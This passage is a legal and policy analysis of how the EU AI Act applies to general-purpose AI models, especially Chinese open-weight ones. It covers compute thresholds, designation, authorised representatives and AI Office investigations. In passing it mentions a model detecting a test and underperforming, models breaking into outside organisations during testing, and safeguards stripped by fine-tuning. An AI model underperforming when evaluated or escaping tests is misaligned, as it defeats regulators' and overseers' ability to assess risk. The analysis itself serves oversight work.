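Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists GLM-5.2 (June 2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, as having unrestricted open weights. Its successor, GLM-5.4, is harder to assess because it is a looped transformer. Willison (2026) reports from Z.ai's description that a group of layers runs several times in each pass, so the same parameters are used in more computation than the formula assumes. If half the active parameters were in a loop that ran four times, the true figure would be two and a half times the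 estimate.

### Notification and the right to contest

The Act relies first on the provider to report its own model. Developers book their chips well in advance, so the European Commission expects a provider to estimate the compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is lower, the provider must keep tracking the total during and after training. In the notice, the provider gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how it was calculated. A Chinese developer that decides to release its model in Europe only after training presumably has two weeks from that decision, because it is not a provider under the Act until then.

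The provider can argue in the same notice that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It has to show this itself with actual or forecast benchmark results, and preferably with details of the architecture and data. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because safeguards are a way of meeting the testing duties and do not exempt the provider from them. That argument would be especially weak for an open-weight model anyway, because users can easily strip out the safeguards.

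A better argument is that the model is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission does not tie "high-impact capabilities" to a fixed level and expects that level to rise. It has been rising quickly. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. Meta could plausibly say that Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is now an ordinary model despite the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train it.

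The testing duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end only when it informs the provider, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond.

### Designation by the Commission

The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk without a notification from the provider, in two cases. Under Article 52(1), the Commission may designate a model when it learns that the model meets the condition for systemic risk and nobody has notified it. The European Commission dates the provider's duties from the moment the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not delay them, and it can also fine the provider for that failure.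 Under Article 52(4), the Commission may designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact even if its compute is below the threshold. The duties then begin when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest, with new reasons.

The European Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII when deciding whether to designate a model under Article 52(4). They include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission adds in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, which matters for models that work as agents.

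The criteria on users suit closed models better than open ones. Annex XIII presumes a high impact on the market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A company that downloads weights from a public repository does not register with the developer, so an open-weight model could be used across Europe yet have no registered business users.

Capability is the more promising ground for designation. Willison (2026) quotes results from a September 2026 test by Anthropic's security researchers on 100 tasks from an internal benchmark for attacking compiled software. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 gained full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials, against 6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. This is one benchmark in one field, run by a competitor, and would not be enough for a designation on its own. But it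 is the kind of evidence relevant to the criteria in Annex XIII, and the Commission could gather it without knowing Z.ai's training compute.

An alert from the scientific panel can also start the process, but the Commission still decides whether to classify the model. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the panel has 60 independent experts and had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. It was too new to have issued alerts about the open-weight models of 2025.

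Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No official list appears to be public as of early December 2026, so there is no public confirmation that the Commission treats any particular open-weight model as carrying systemic risk. The AI Office evidently has a working view of which models do, since the lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55 in August 2026.

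Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason for delaying the list. The name of a published model is already public, although a provider might object that listing the model would reveal roughly how much compute it used. Without the list, a German firm that builds on DeepSeek V4-Pro cannot look up whether DeepSeek owes it documentation.

### Capable models below the threshold

No one can apply the threshold without knowing how much compute was used to train the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists computational resources among the contents of the technical documentation, but exempt providers do not have to write that documentation. They therefore have no duty to record for the authorities the figure their exemption depends on. The AI Office can still ask for it, but a developer abroad may not answer.

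Outsiders can only estimate a model's training compute. To find large models whose developers had disclosed little, Epoch AI searched benchmarks and leaderboards, including two focused on China, for models that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. This is a sensible way to identify candidates, but it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get the same scores with less compute, as DeepSeek did.

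The Commission recognised the problem early. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, according to *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, a 2025 report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The first observation is a reason to raise the threshold and the second a reason to lower it. He thought the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had experts study the question, and one of their six reports covers compute thresholds (JRC, 2025). Yet the law as of 27 July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

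Read literally, Article 51 makes high-impact capabilities enough to trigger the testing duties, and the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. A developer whose model matched the best in the world but was trained with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore owe those duties without any decision by the Commission. But the Act requires "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" to establish such capabilities, and the Commission's guidelines leave it to later legislation to specify those tools and methodologies. Until that legislation specifies them, a provider below the threshold can reasonably wait for the Commission to designate its model.

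Distillation makes the gap wider. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The European Commission does not count the compute that went into training the teacher, only what the teacher spends on writing private training text. Suppose a laboratory has a teacher that took 10^26 FLOP to train, ten times the threshold:

- The teacher has 100 billion active parameters and writes one trillion tokens for the student, which takes 2 × 10^11 × 10^12, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP.
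- The student has 30 billion active parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The student model's training compute totals 2 × 10^24 floating-point operations, a fifth of the threshold. The laboratory can therefore publish it under the MIT licence and claim the exemption, even if it performs nearly as well as the teacher. The result would be different if the student started from the teacher's weights, because the Commission also counts the compute used to train any weights that a developer reuses.

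A developer can also distil a competitor's model by collecting its answers through an API. CSIS reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this for R1, and that the White House's AI adviser said there was substantial evidence. Even if the accusation is true, OpenAI's training compute would not count towards R1's.

The Act lets the Commission handle all these cases by designation, and CSIS noted in 2025 that the Commission could designate R1. CSIS also saw a risk that the top tier would grow beyond the handful of companies legislators had expected, because if a cheaply trained model belongs there, so might every European start-up that uses the same method. The Commission can limit this by designating models one at a time, based on measured capabilities, without treating an efficient training method as suspicious in itself.

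### Models that are not general-purpose

Some potentially dangerous models fall outside the testing duties because they are not general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but the developer offers the two larger ones only through an API with safety filters.

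Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They call these ratings subjective and cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world danger.

The downloadable version of ESM3 is free for academic and research purposes, and a licence limited to those purposes would not qualify for the open-source exemption. It is less clear whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model, because the definition requires "significant generality" without saying whether a wide range of tasks within one science is enough. Recital 98 supports including ESM3, since it treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The Commission's guidelines suggest excluding it, because ESM3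 produces none of the outputs that count under their test (human language, images or video) and they give models of physical systems as examples of narrow ones.

Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the inputs and outputs that matter for designation. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and ESM3 probably does not qualify as one under the Commission's own guidelines.

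Qureshi and colleagues wrongly state that the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. Their figures for that version, 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, give about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold. The larger number appears to belong to the version with 98 billion parameters. The smallest version, the one anyone can download, therefore fails the Commission's test on compute as well as on language, so the case for including it is weaker than their paper suggests.

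Qureshi and colleagues recommend that the Commission designate ESM3 and update its guidelines. They also consider amending the Act so that a model can carry systemic risk without being general-purpose, and adding biological models to the EU's export controls. The Commission should revise the guidelines first, because it can do so alone and because the developer would cite them in court if it designated ESM3 while they still excluded such models.

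### Is the exemption too generous?

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) presents the exemption as recognition that open source promotes research, innovation and growth. The European Commission adds that published weights and documentation already provide much of the transparency the lifted duties are meant to ensure. Another argument is practical. A small group that gives its model away has no income from it to pay for a representative in the EU, and if the Act required one, the group's easiest response would be to exclude Europeans.

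Critics say the Act requires too little openness in exchange for the exemption. inno3, a French open-source consultancy, calls the Act's definition minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor any practical chance of reproducing the model. The weights also do not show how the developer tested the model, and the exemption removes the documentation that would contain the results.

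Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, objects that regulators cannot check the licence status and compute that providers declare. He is too pessimistic about licences, which anyone can read, but largely right about compute. He also writes that 97% of Chinese open-source models have permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic training data, and he treats this as a failure to meet the Act's definition. He gives no source for the figures, and the definition does not require disclosure of training data. If the 12% figure is accurate, it probably indicates a breach of the duty to publish a training summary, which applies whatever the licence.

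For small models the exemption seems justified, since the AI Office would learn little it needs to know from the waived paperwork. It is too generous for models just below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Some of the largest technology companies in China benefit from it there, and a modest error in the compute estimate can determine whether anyone has to test the model. The legislators could keep the exemption but make it conditional on publishing the training compute. Providers above the threshold already have to report that figure to the Commission, and open-weight developers would only need to add one line to the model's public description.

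## What does an authorised representative give the AI Office?

An authorised representative gives the AI Office a contact in the EU, a copy of the provider's documentation and, if the representative meets its obligations, a warning when the provider breaks the law. The AI Office cannot fine the representative. Every provider outside the EU needs a representative unless the open-source exemption covers its model. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so a foreign developer of one always needs a representative.

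### The steps in Article 54

The law firm Stephenson Harwood traces the idea to recital 82 of the Act in *The Role of the Authorised Representative under the EU AI Act* (2024). Someone established in the EU should always be able to give the authorities the information they need about a product's compliance. The recital concerns AI systems, but Article 54 applies the same idea to models. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the article sets out these steps:

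1. Before placing the model on the EU market, the provider appoints the representative by written mandate. The mandate must empower the representative to carry out the tasks below, and the provider must enable it to do so.
2. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and has met its duties under Article 53 and, for a systemic-risk model, Article 55.
3. It keeps a copy of the documentation and the provider's contact details available to the AI Office and national authorities for ten years after the model reaches the market.
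4. On a reasoned request, it gives the AI Office everything needed to demonstrate compliance. It also cooperates in any action the authorities take over the model, even when another company has built the model into its own product.
5. The AI Office may address the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider" on all compliance matters.
6. If the representative considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why.

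In the second step, the representative must check the paperwork and also verify that the provider has fulfilled the testing duties. A firm in Vienna, for example, would have to judge whether a laboratory in Hangzhou tested its model to the state of the art. Friedl notes in a briefing for the law firm Taylor Wessing that this can require access to a wide range of internal documents.

Under Article 54, a representative has to show the AI Office its mandate only if the office asks for it, and must do so in an official EU language. The article creates no public register of representatives. For high-risk AI systems, by contrast, Stephenson Harwood points out that the provider must name its representative in the instructions for use and in the system's registration.

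### An address, a file and a warning

The address matters because, under the EU treaties, a Commission decision addressed to a company takes effect only when the Commission notifies the company of it. If the Commission can notify a representative instead, a provider in China cannot object that the decision should have been sent there. The provider might argue that Article 54 covers only matters of "ensuring compliance", and that a fine falls outside it because it punishes a past breach. This argument is weak, since fines are one of the Act's main means of ensuring compliance.

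A representative also makes it easier for a provider to reply. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, either the provider or its representative may supply the information the Commission requests. The procedural rules for these cases, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), require formal documents to carry a qualified electronic signature, a type of digital signature regulated by EU law. Anyone who comments on behalf of a provider on the Commission's preliminary findings must also give written proof of their authority. A professional representative can arrange the signature and the proof in advance, while a developer that has never dealt with an EU authority may need weeks.

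The file is probably more valuable, because it includes the provider's test results. Once a copy is in the EU, the AI Office can obtain it without the provider's help, even if the provider's government later forbids it to answer foreign regulators.

But the file contains only what the provider chose to send. Article 54 does not require the provider to give its representative the model's weights or the raw outputs of its tests, and it sets no timetable for updating the file. A provider could test its model again after release, find a new danger and leave its representative with the old results.

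Any breach of the Act can trigger the warning, from a missing copyright policy to an untested weapons risk, and the article offers no milder step than resignation. In practice, a representative would presumably raise the problem with the provider first and allow time to fix it. If that fails and the representative resigns, the AI Office learns of the breach but loses its EU contact for the provider.

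The AI Office may also lose the file when a representative's mandate ends, because Article 54 does not say what happens to the documents. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, by contrast, requires an agreement on transferring documents when a manufacturer changes its representative. Article 54 also does not expressly require the provider to appoint a successor for a model already on the market. The Commission would probably insist on one, since requiring a representative to keep the documents for ten years makes little sense if the provider need not replace one who resigns.

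### Can the Commission fine the representative?

No provision in the Act clearly allows fines on the authorised representative of a general-purpose model provider. *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission, authorises fines on the providers and does not mention their representatives. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the penalties chapter, Article 99 lists representatives, but only for their obligations under Article 22, which concerns high-risk AI systems.

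Friedl suggests that representatives in general may face fines, because the Act counts them among the "operators" it regulates and Article 99 lists them. A chart in *EU AI Act Decoded*, by another law firm, Steptoe, limits that part of Article 99 to AI systems and puts model providers under Article 101, which fits the text better.

A stronger argument for liability rests on Article 99(1), which requires member states to set penalties for any infringement of the Act by operators. A representative that ignores its tasks under Article 54 arguably commits such an infringement. But only the Commission may enforce Chapter V, which includes Article 54, so a national authority probably could not bring a case.

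The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, left Articles 54 and 101 unchanged. It gave the AI Office new powers to fine companies over AI systems built on their own models, such as a developer's chatbot app, but those powers apply only to the providers of such systems and to deployers in the same group as the provider. The Commission therefore cannot fine a model provider's representative for neglecting its tasks, though the representative may have to compensate its client for breach of contract.

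Other EU laws treat representatives differently:

| Law | Whom the representative acts for | What the representative is liable for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 54 | Providers of general-purpose models | No fine provided for |
| AI Act, Article 22 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Its own duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Digital Services Act, Article 13 | Online intermediaries, such as platforms and hosting services | The service's breaches of the Act |
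| GDPR, Article 27 | Companies that handle personal data | Its own limited duties |
| Medical Devices Regulation, Article 11 | Manufacturers of medical devices | Defective devices, jointly with a manufacturer that has broken its obligations |

The most useful comparison is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. Its Article 13 lets authorities hold a service's legal representative liable for the service's failures, while still pursuing the service itself. The service must give its representative the powers and resources to comply with official decisions, and must publish the representative's contact details.

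The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is closer to the AI Act. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, rejected full liability for representatives in its guidelines. An authority may send the representative a fine imposed on its client, but the client owes the money. Some lawyers had expected full liability because the GDPR's preamble says that a representative should be subject to enforcement proceedings if its client breaks the rules. In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), the English High Court likewise threw out a claim against a representative for alleged breaches by the American company it represented. The law firm Taylor Wessing adds that a representative could be fined for breaching its own duties.

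Even so, *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a study of how regulators dealt with the Chinese developer, calls the GDPR's requirement to appoint a representative an important enforcement lever. A representative can apparently help a regulator even if it isn't liable for the company it represents.

Making representatives fully liable for AI model providers' failures might do more harm than good. A small firm cannot insure itself against the failures of a laboratory it does not control, so it would turn down the riskiest clients or demand a large deposit. The developers that the AI Office most needs to reach might then find nobody willing to represent them. Making representatives liable only for their own tasks would avoid most of this problem, and the Act already does this for high-risk systems. A firm that keeps no file or stays silent about an obvious breach should face a fine under Article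 54 as well.

### When a provider appoints nobody

A provider that needs a representative and releases its model without one breaks Article 54 on the day of release, unless the later deadline for older models applies. If the Commission designates a model that the exemption previously covered, and the model is already out, the provider can no longer appoint a representative before release, so the Commission would presumably have to give it some time.

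Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can tell the provider to appoint a representative. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. The Commission could also ask the provider to withdraw the model, but that would probably be disproportionate if the only breach were a missing representative, at least until the provider had ignored a request to appoint one.

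The provider also risks a fine for failing to appoint a representative and for ignoring a request under Article 93. Since a fine requires intent or negligence, a provider might avoid one if it had reasonably estimated that its model was below the compute threshold and therefore exempt, but only until the Commission told it otherwise. The five-year limit on imposing a fine offers little protection, because under the procedural rules the period for a continuing breach starts only when the breach ends.

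For models, Article 101 gives the Commission the power to impose this fine. *The hidden cost of not appointing an AI Act Authorised Representative*, by 24hour-AR, a firm that sells representation, places the fine under Article 99 instead. Article 99 sets the same maximum but leaves the fining of private companies mainly to national authorities.

Data protection authorities have enforced a similar duty. In 2021 the Dutch authority announced a €525,000 fine against LocateFamily.com, a website that published people's addresses and had no office in the EU, for not appointing a representative. It also ordered the site to appoint one and threatened penalties of up to €120,000 if it did not.

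The AI Office has announced no such fine against a model provider, but it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler infers from them that the AI Office expects providers to have a representative in place. He is well informed because his firm, Prighter, represents model providers, but the firm also earns money when more providers appoint a representative.

### How can the Commission notify a company with no EU address?

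Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must then notify the provider of its decision. If the provider has no representative, the Commission has to find another way to deliver the findings and the decision.

The European Commission's procedural rules do little to help it deliver documents to a provider outside the EU. Both sides must send documents digitally, with registered mail and hand delivery allowed as fallbacks only for documents sent to the Commission. The rules specify when the Commission counts as having received a document, but not when a provider does. They also contain no special procedure for a company with no EU address.

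The Commission would therefore have to rely on general EU law. In *Continental Can* (1973), the Court of Justice held that the Commission had properly notified an American packaging company because the decision had reached the company and the company was able to read it. Refusing to read it would not make the notification invalid. In *ICI* (1972), the Commission fined a British chemical company before the United Kingdom joined the European Communities, and delivered the decision to the company's German subsidiary. The Court held that a mistake in notification would not make the decision invalid, though it might stop the time limit for a challenge from running.

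These cases help against a developer that has received a decision and pretends otherwise, but they are less useful against one that stays silent. Continental Can and ICI both went to court, so there was little doubt that they knew of the decisions against them. A developer with no European business may neither answer nor sue, and the Commission must then prove by other means that the decision arrived. An email to the support address on a model's download page would be weak evidence. Delivery to an EU subsidiary, or to a lawyer authorised to accept documents for the developer, would be much stronger.

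The Commission could post the decision to China, but doing so is diplomatically sensitive. Some governments regard sending foreign official documents directly to recipients in their territory as an exercise of power there, which the *Lotus* judgment forbids without permission. China formally objects to delivery by post under the 1965 Hague Service Convention. That treaty covers only civil and commercial cases, not a regulator's fine, but the objection suggests how Beijing might react. The Commission could use diplomatic channels instead, but that would take longer and China might not cooperate.

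At present, a provider that appoints no representative is harder to notify than one that obeys the law. A public notice might solve this problem. When the EU puts people on a sanctions list and does not know their address, it notifies them through its Official Journal. The Commission could add a similar rule for providers that have failed to appoint a representative, with a period for them to come forward. A provider could object that it never had a fair chance to be heard, but the objection would be weak if the Commission had first tried every known address and the provider had caused the difficulty by breaking Article 54.

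### Who sells the service, and what can they check?

A provider can appoint its own EU subsidiary or an outside firm as its representative. Several firms now sell this service, including EDPO and 24hour-AR. Many of these firms already represented foreign companies under the GDPR, where the work is mostly keeping records and forwarding letters.

Prighter's sales page, *Authorised Representative for General Purpose AI Providers* (2025), lists four plans at €39 to €440 a month. The most expensive costs €4,752 for a year paid in advance, and the maximum fine for a provider without a representative is more than 3,000 times that. Cost is therefore unlikely to explain why a large laboratory would refuse to appoint a representative. Such a laboratory is more likely to worry about handing over internal documents and becoming easier to pursue.

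Prighter offers to keep the technical documentation ready for an audit and to handle registration, contact with the authorities, and later changes to the model or its risk classification. Its sales page does not list checking safety tests as a service. At an assumed rate of €200 an hour, the most expensive plan would pay for about two hours of work a month, which is enough to maintain a file but far too little to examine a frontier model.

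How much a representative can verify depends on what it tries to establish:

- It can easily check whether the documentation is complete, by comparing it with the list in the Act's Annex XI.
- To find out whether the laboratory really ran the tests it describes, it would need logs, samples of the model's answers and conversations with staff.
- Whether the tests were good enough is a question for specialists. A laboratory can report that its model failed to help with a cyberattack when the testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts.

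The last check is somewhat easier with an open-weight model, because the representative can download it and repeat some of the tests without the developer's permission. The representative would still need expensive hardware and people who know how to test for dangerous capabilities. More realistically, it could hire an outside evaluator at the developer's expense.

The representative also has little incentive to look closely. The provider pays it, and if it discovers a breach it must resign and lose the client, whereas the Commission cannot fine it for missing one. The contract may weaken its position further. Stephenson Harwood advise providers to consider strict confidentiality terms and both sides to agree caps on liability. A confidentiality clause should not override the statutory duty to inform the AI Office, but a nervous representative might still hesitate. A subsidiary acting as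 representative has better access to the laboratory's work, but it seems very unlikely to resign and report its own parent.

A firm with many clients has a reputation to protect, because it deals with the same authorities on behalf of all of them. If the AI Office caught it vouching for tests that never took place, the Office would put little trust in its other files. This gives the firm a reason to avoid obvious fraud, but probably not to question a plausible report. The AI Office should therefore treat a representative's file as the provider's own account of its tests, which may not have been independently checked.

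As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a Chinese developer appointing a representative under the AI Act. Pulse-Z's *Too much data, too little protection* identifies DeepSeek's representative in Vienna as a Prighter company, but that company acts under the GDPR, and its appointment does not satisfy Article 54 of the AI Act. Prighter advertises experience with "well-known" model providers but does not name them.

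Some Chinese developers may have appointed representatives without announcing it. The Commission's template for the public training summary has a field for the representative's name, but few Chinese developers publish a summary. In *Enforcement day is here!* (2026), AIAL, a research laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, found only one Chinese provider that had published one, MiniMax. The exemption covers many Chinese open-weight models, so their developers don't need a representative for them. But Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max probably exceeds the compute threshold, and if it does, Alibaba should have appointed a representative before releasing the model in the EU.

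## How can the AI Office investigate a provider that does not cooperate?

The AI Office can send any provider questions and demand access to its model, but a company with no presence or assets in the EU can ignore them. If the model's weights are public, the AI Office can download and test them without the company's help. These tests may show that the model is dangerous, but they do not show what the company itself tested before release, and the records of that work are usually on the company's own computers.

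### From a request to an evaluation

An investigation normally begins with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The request can cover the provider's own test results. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The Commission can send such a request only to the provider. Under the Digital Services Act, it can also question other businesses likely to know about a suspected breach, but the AI Act gives it no such power over Hugging Face or a German manufacturer that uses a Chinese model. Those companies can still volunteer what they know. The Commission has also launched a secure tool that lets people who work with a provider report violations. An engineer in Hangzhou could use it, though EU law could do little to protect her from her employer or a Chinese prosecutor.

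Before it requests information or access, the AI Office may invite the provider to a structured dialogue about how the company tests its models and what safeguards it uses. The Act sets no penalty for declining, so this step is of little use against a company that doesn't want to talk.

The AI Office can then evaluate the model under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board and have one of two grounds: the provider's information was insufficient to assess compliance, or the AI Office wants to investigate the risks of a systemic-risk model, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. A provider that ignores a request for information creates the first ground. The second requires no earlier request, but the model must already count as a systemic-risk model, if necessary through designation by the Commission.

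A provider that ignores a request commits a separate breach, for which the European Commission can fine it. Under the Commission's procedural rules, each request for information or access, and each invitation to a dialogue, also restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine, even if the provider does not answer. Restarts can normally extend the period to as much as ten years, so a company gains little by waiting.

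### What access can the Commission demand?

The procedural rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission requests access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, it can demand:

- access through an API, or the internal access that the provider's own employees have;
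- the source code and the weights;
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running.

The European Commission can also set minimum speeds, which matter because some tests require thousands of attempts. The provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. A tight limit on daily queries would be one example.

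The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. A provider that could read the evaluators' prompts would learn which dangers they suspected, and it could block the model's answers about those dangers before the evaluation ended.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model already has much of this access. The AI Office can run the model on its own machines, where the provider cannot log anything, and can examine the model's internal state as closely as it likes. It still needs the provider's cooperation to access the training code, the provider's servers and any unreleased versions of the model.

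The Commission normally selects independent experts for an evaluation through a public call, and it may keep a standing list of suitable applicants. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. In judging experts' independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, whether the Commission has appointed them before, and what contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

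A contract with a provider does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would exclude many of the best testers, since AI companies are their main customers. But a Chinese developer could reasonably object to an evaluator that gets most of its income from an American competitor. The rules let providers submit such objections, and the Commission may end an appointment if they clearly prove that the expert fails the criteria.

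### The first requests

Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled its first letters, dated 24 August 2026, "Simple request for information". The Commission uses the same term in competition cases and under the Digital Services Act, where a company that ignores a simple request risks no fine until the Commission follows it with a formal decision. The AI Act does not make this distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. Yet Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission would send a new request to a company that did not reply, and that the company would risk a fine only if it ignored that one too. The Commission seems to have chosen a gentler procedure than the Act requires, which gives an unresponsive developer more time.

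The press often reported that more than thirty companies received the requests. The figure comes from the Commission, but it does not mean that thirty companies had to explain their safety tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security, while more than thirty companies had received separate questions about copyright. The security questions concerned:

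- protection of the model against theft, by people or by an AI;
- the access that the developer gives to outside evaluators;
- what the developer does with safety recommendations from outside;
- how it monitors use of the model after release.

In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) reports a spokesman's account that does not distinguish between the two sets of questions. Virkkunen's account is more precise, and it fits Mätzler's report that only providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

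The Commission has not said whether any Chinese developer was among the recipients. Its spokesman told Borak that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, but "Asia" could mean South Korea or Japan. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes Virkkunen describing them as located across the world.

Some Chinese companies probably received the Commission's copyright questions. Virkkunen said that the Commission had written to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. AIAL found that only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, had published a summary, so almost all of them fit the first description. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. As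 of early December 2026, there is no public information on whether any Chinese company replied.

If a provider does not respond, the AI Office has only public information to examine. It has more to work with in the case of OpenAI and Anthropic, which voluntarily gave it documents after their models broke into outside organisations during testing. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and requested more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

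### Testing the weights without permission

The AI Office can download and modify an open-weight model released under the MIT licence without relying on Article 92. If it wants to use the results in a case against the provider, it would still be wise to consult the AI Board and treat the work as a formal evaluation. It should also record a checksum, a short code computed from the file, to prove that it tested exactly the weights the developer had published. The developer cannot change the AI Office's stored copy the way it can update a model behind an API at any time.

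A public authority can afford the hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights take up about a terabyte of memory. Two servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each can hold them.

The AI Office can then remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning, as a malicious user would. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Volkov of Palisade Research stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on a single graphics chip. The model keeps its knowledge, so the evaluators can measure what it could do for someone determined to misuse it.

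A more demanding test also trains the model in the dangerous skill itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this in 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, by training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack. The resulting model still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. The AI Office could run the same kind of test on a Chinese model whose developer had never tried it, though it would need skilled staff and more computing power than stripping safeguards requires.

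Unlimited access also makes the results more reliable. Suppose that a model succeeds at a dangerous task with a probability of 0.04 on each independent attempt, which was GLM-5.3's success rate in Anthropic's test. The chance that evaluators see at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.96^n

If a dangerous capability appears in 4% of attempts, evaluators have only a 56% chance of seeing it at least once in 20 attempts, so a small test could easily miss it. They need 74 attempts to raise the chance to 95%. A provider that limits queries can make such a capability hard to find, whereas evaluators who run the model on their own servers can repeat the task as often as they like.

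If these tests find no dangerous capability, that may mean only that the evaluators used poor tools or that the model detected the test and performed below its ability. A bad result for the published weights also doesn't prove that the developer's own chatbot is equally unsafe, because the developer places filters around the chatbot. Those filters are a weak defence of the open-weight release, which doesn't include them.

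### What can each kind of evidence prove?

Testing the weights is most useful for showing that a provider failed to mitigate a risk, and much less useful for proving that the provider never tested the model.

| Possible breach | What tests of public weights show | What else could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| No notification of a model above the compute threshold (Article 52) | The number of parameters, but not the number of training tokens | Records of the training run, or the developer's own publications |
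| No public summary of training content (Article 53) | Nothing | A search of the developer's website and download pages |
| No technical documentation, where Article 53 requires it | Nothing | Failure to produce it on request |
| No evaluation or adversarial testing (Article 55) | At most an inference, if the danger is obvious | Dated test logs, reports by outside evaluators, statements by staff |
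| Failure to mitigate a systemic risk (Article 55) | Strong evidence, if the model gives dangerous help and its safeguards fail easily | The developer's own risk assessment |
| Failure to report a serious incident (Article 55) | Nothing | Reports from victims, and messages that show when the developer knew |
| Poor protection of servers (Article 55) | Nothing | Access to the servers, or a security audit |
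| Ignoring a request for information (Article 91) | Nothing | The Commission's own correspondence |

Suppose evaluators ask a systemic-risk model in plain words how to make a nerve agent, and it gives them a correct recipe. Any competent test would have revealed this, so the provider either failed to test the model properly or knew of the danger and released it anyway. The Commission does not have to establish which, because the provider failed to mitigate the risk in both cases.

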